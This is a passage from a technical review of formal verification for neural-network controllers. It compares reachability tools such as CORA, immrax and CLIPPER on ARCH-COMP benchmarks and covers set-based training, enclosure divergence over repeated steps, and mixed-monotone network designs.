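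*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this to controllers that learn by trial and error. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how good they are. The method passes a set of states through the actor, then passes the states and resulting actions through the critic. Both networks receive gradients for whole sets.

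In a closed loop, a smaller control set also makes the next state set smaller. This effect repeats over the robot's 30 control periods, so a modest improvement in each pass can save a lot of splitting. However, the result comes from a single pair of controllers, and their verification times don't show whether set-based training made the robot slower or less efficient.

Another option is to simplify the controller's input. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) discusses controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and treat all states in a cell alike. The verifier then looks up the action for each cell instead of bounding a network over a continuous region. Earlier experiments found that even coarse cells often cause little loss of performance on standard control tasks.

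### When the tools analyse different loops

The fourth ARCH-COMP tool, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, in which the control changes at every instant. This can change whether a system meets its specification. On the single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the sampled controller meets its specification, but under continuous feedback immrax found a simulation that enters the required range too late. The violation is real for the continuous-feedback system, but applying that verdict to the sampled controller would give a false unsafe verdict that tighter bounds could not fix.

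The result for attitude control, where the network applies torques to a rotating body, is less clear. Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as falsified in their table but write in the text that immrax verified the benchmark. The other three tools verified the sampled version. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) had already named attitude control as one of two benchmarks where immrax's results differed, which fits the table better than the text. The confusion may come from the benchmark's description, in which the system must avoid an unsafe set but the tools must show that this specification "does not hold". Until someone resolves the contradiction, the entry is poor evidence of a violation.

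Replacing continuous time with discrete steps can also change the verdict. *Closing the Loop* analyses the ARCH-COMP systems with forward Euler steps, which assume that the state changes at a constant rate throughout each control period. Sampled trajectories then indicated that the single pendulum and two versions of TORA, a cart stabilised by a rotating weight, fail their specifications. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach had proved that all three systems meet their specifications in continuous time.

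### An enclosure that diverges while the system settles

*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (October 2026) shows that repeated passes through a network can produce large errors. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff trained networks to predict the water levels in two connected tanks four seconds later, then fed each output zonotope back in as the next input set for up to 40 steps. The network replaces the plant and the inflow is constant, so there is no controller and the test isolates the error from repeated passes.

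The experiment used six trained networks, three with three layers and three with eight. Each was run from 20 input sets, giving 60 runs per depth. The enclosures were judged against the spread of 2,000 sampled trajectories.

With three layers, the enclosure grew from 1.3 to 4.3 times the sampled size over 33 steps. With eight layers, its median size passed a million after 11 steps and reached 2.9 × 10³⁷ after 30. Meanwhile, the sampled set shrank by a factor of more than 10,000 because the water levels were settling. The calculation failed in 26 of the 60 runs, after the numbers became too large.

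In 19 of the eight-layer runs, the set did not diverge and stayed below a size of 10. This suggests a threshold size. While the set is small, the system's natural contraction can outweigh the error added at each step. Once the set is large enough, more neurons become unstable, the bounds get looser, and the next set is even larger.

Limiting the number of generators did not start the divergence. With a higher limit, the enclosure still first exceeded 100 times the sampled size at the same median step.

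The study's alternative is a network that subtracts one subnetwork's output from another's. Neither output can decrease when an input increases. For an input box from l to u, the upper bound is the first subnetwork's value at u minus the second's value at l, and the lower bound swaps l and u, so computing both bounds takes only two runs of the network. When this calculation was repeated over time, the enclosure stayed close to the sampled set, even with eight layers.

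The setup of the comparison favours the new design in two ways. The two methods ran on different networks, so the results don't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the bounding method. The tanks are also unusually well suited to the design, because raising either water level never lowers a later one. Even so, the study supports training networks to be easier to verify. In a separate test with three-layer networks of the new type, training with a small penalty on the enclosure's size shrank the enclosure from 1.88 times the sampled range to almost exactly that range, while the network's accuracy score, R², fell only from 0.9999 to 0.9998. A penalty 100 times as strong lowered R² to 0.86.

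### Splitting in the middle of a trajectory

*Closing the Loop*, from September 2026, applies branch and bound to the whole trajectory at once. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett's tool, CLIPPER, joins all the time steps into one graph that contains the network's neurons and linear bounds on the plant's equations.

CLIPPER first encloses the states at each step in a box, which is fast but discards the links between variables and between time steps. If it can't prove the property with these boxes, it substitutes the bounds backwards through the graph to the initial states, which restores those links. It can also split the range of a state variable at an intermediate step, such as a car's heading halfway through a turn, whereas ordinary input splitting can only divide the initial states.

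With 96 pieces, also splitting intermediate states made the final set 1.4 times smaller on the unicycle, a simple car model, and 1.7 times smaller on attitude control, but took 15% to 25% longer.

The authors report that CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 discrete-time instances, compared with eight for CORA and seven for immrax. These totals include four instances whose specifications do not hold, where a tool only had to compute the reachable sets. Of the eight that appear to hold, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. No tool proved the quadrotor or docking instances, even though CORA had proved the continuous-time quadrotor in 33 seconds.

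CORA was faster on the unicycle and on both navigation tasks. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably due to the wrapping effect, because the reachable sets rotate as the vehicle turns and CLIPPER reports them as boxes. The controller trained with sets was again easier to verify. CORA took 7 seconds instead of 265, and CLIPPER took 106 seconds instead of 865.

CLIPPER can also split neurons, but it never did so on these benchmarks. Most of the error came from the plant. On the unicycle, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass. A tighter ReLU relaxation would therefore have done little to reduce the error on this system, but tighter bounds on the plant's equations could have helped.

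A larger test used an emergency braking system whose controller sees images of the road. An earlier study had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. *Closing the Loop* settles 1,116 of these. For 1,105 of them, a simple calculation showed that drag alone would stop the car in time, even if the network never braked. Bounding the network settled only 11 more. The other 2,752 cells remain undecided, and simulations have found no violation in any of them.
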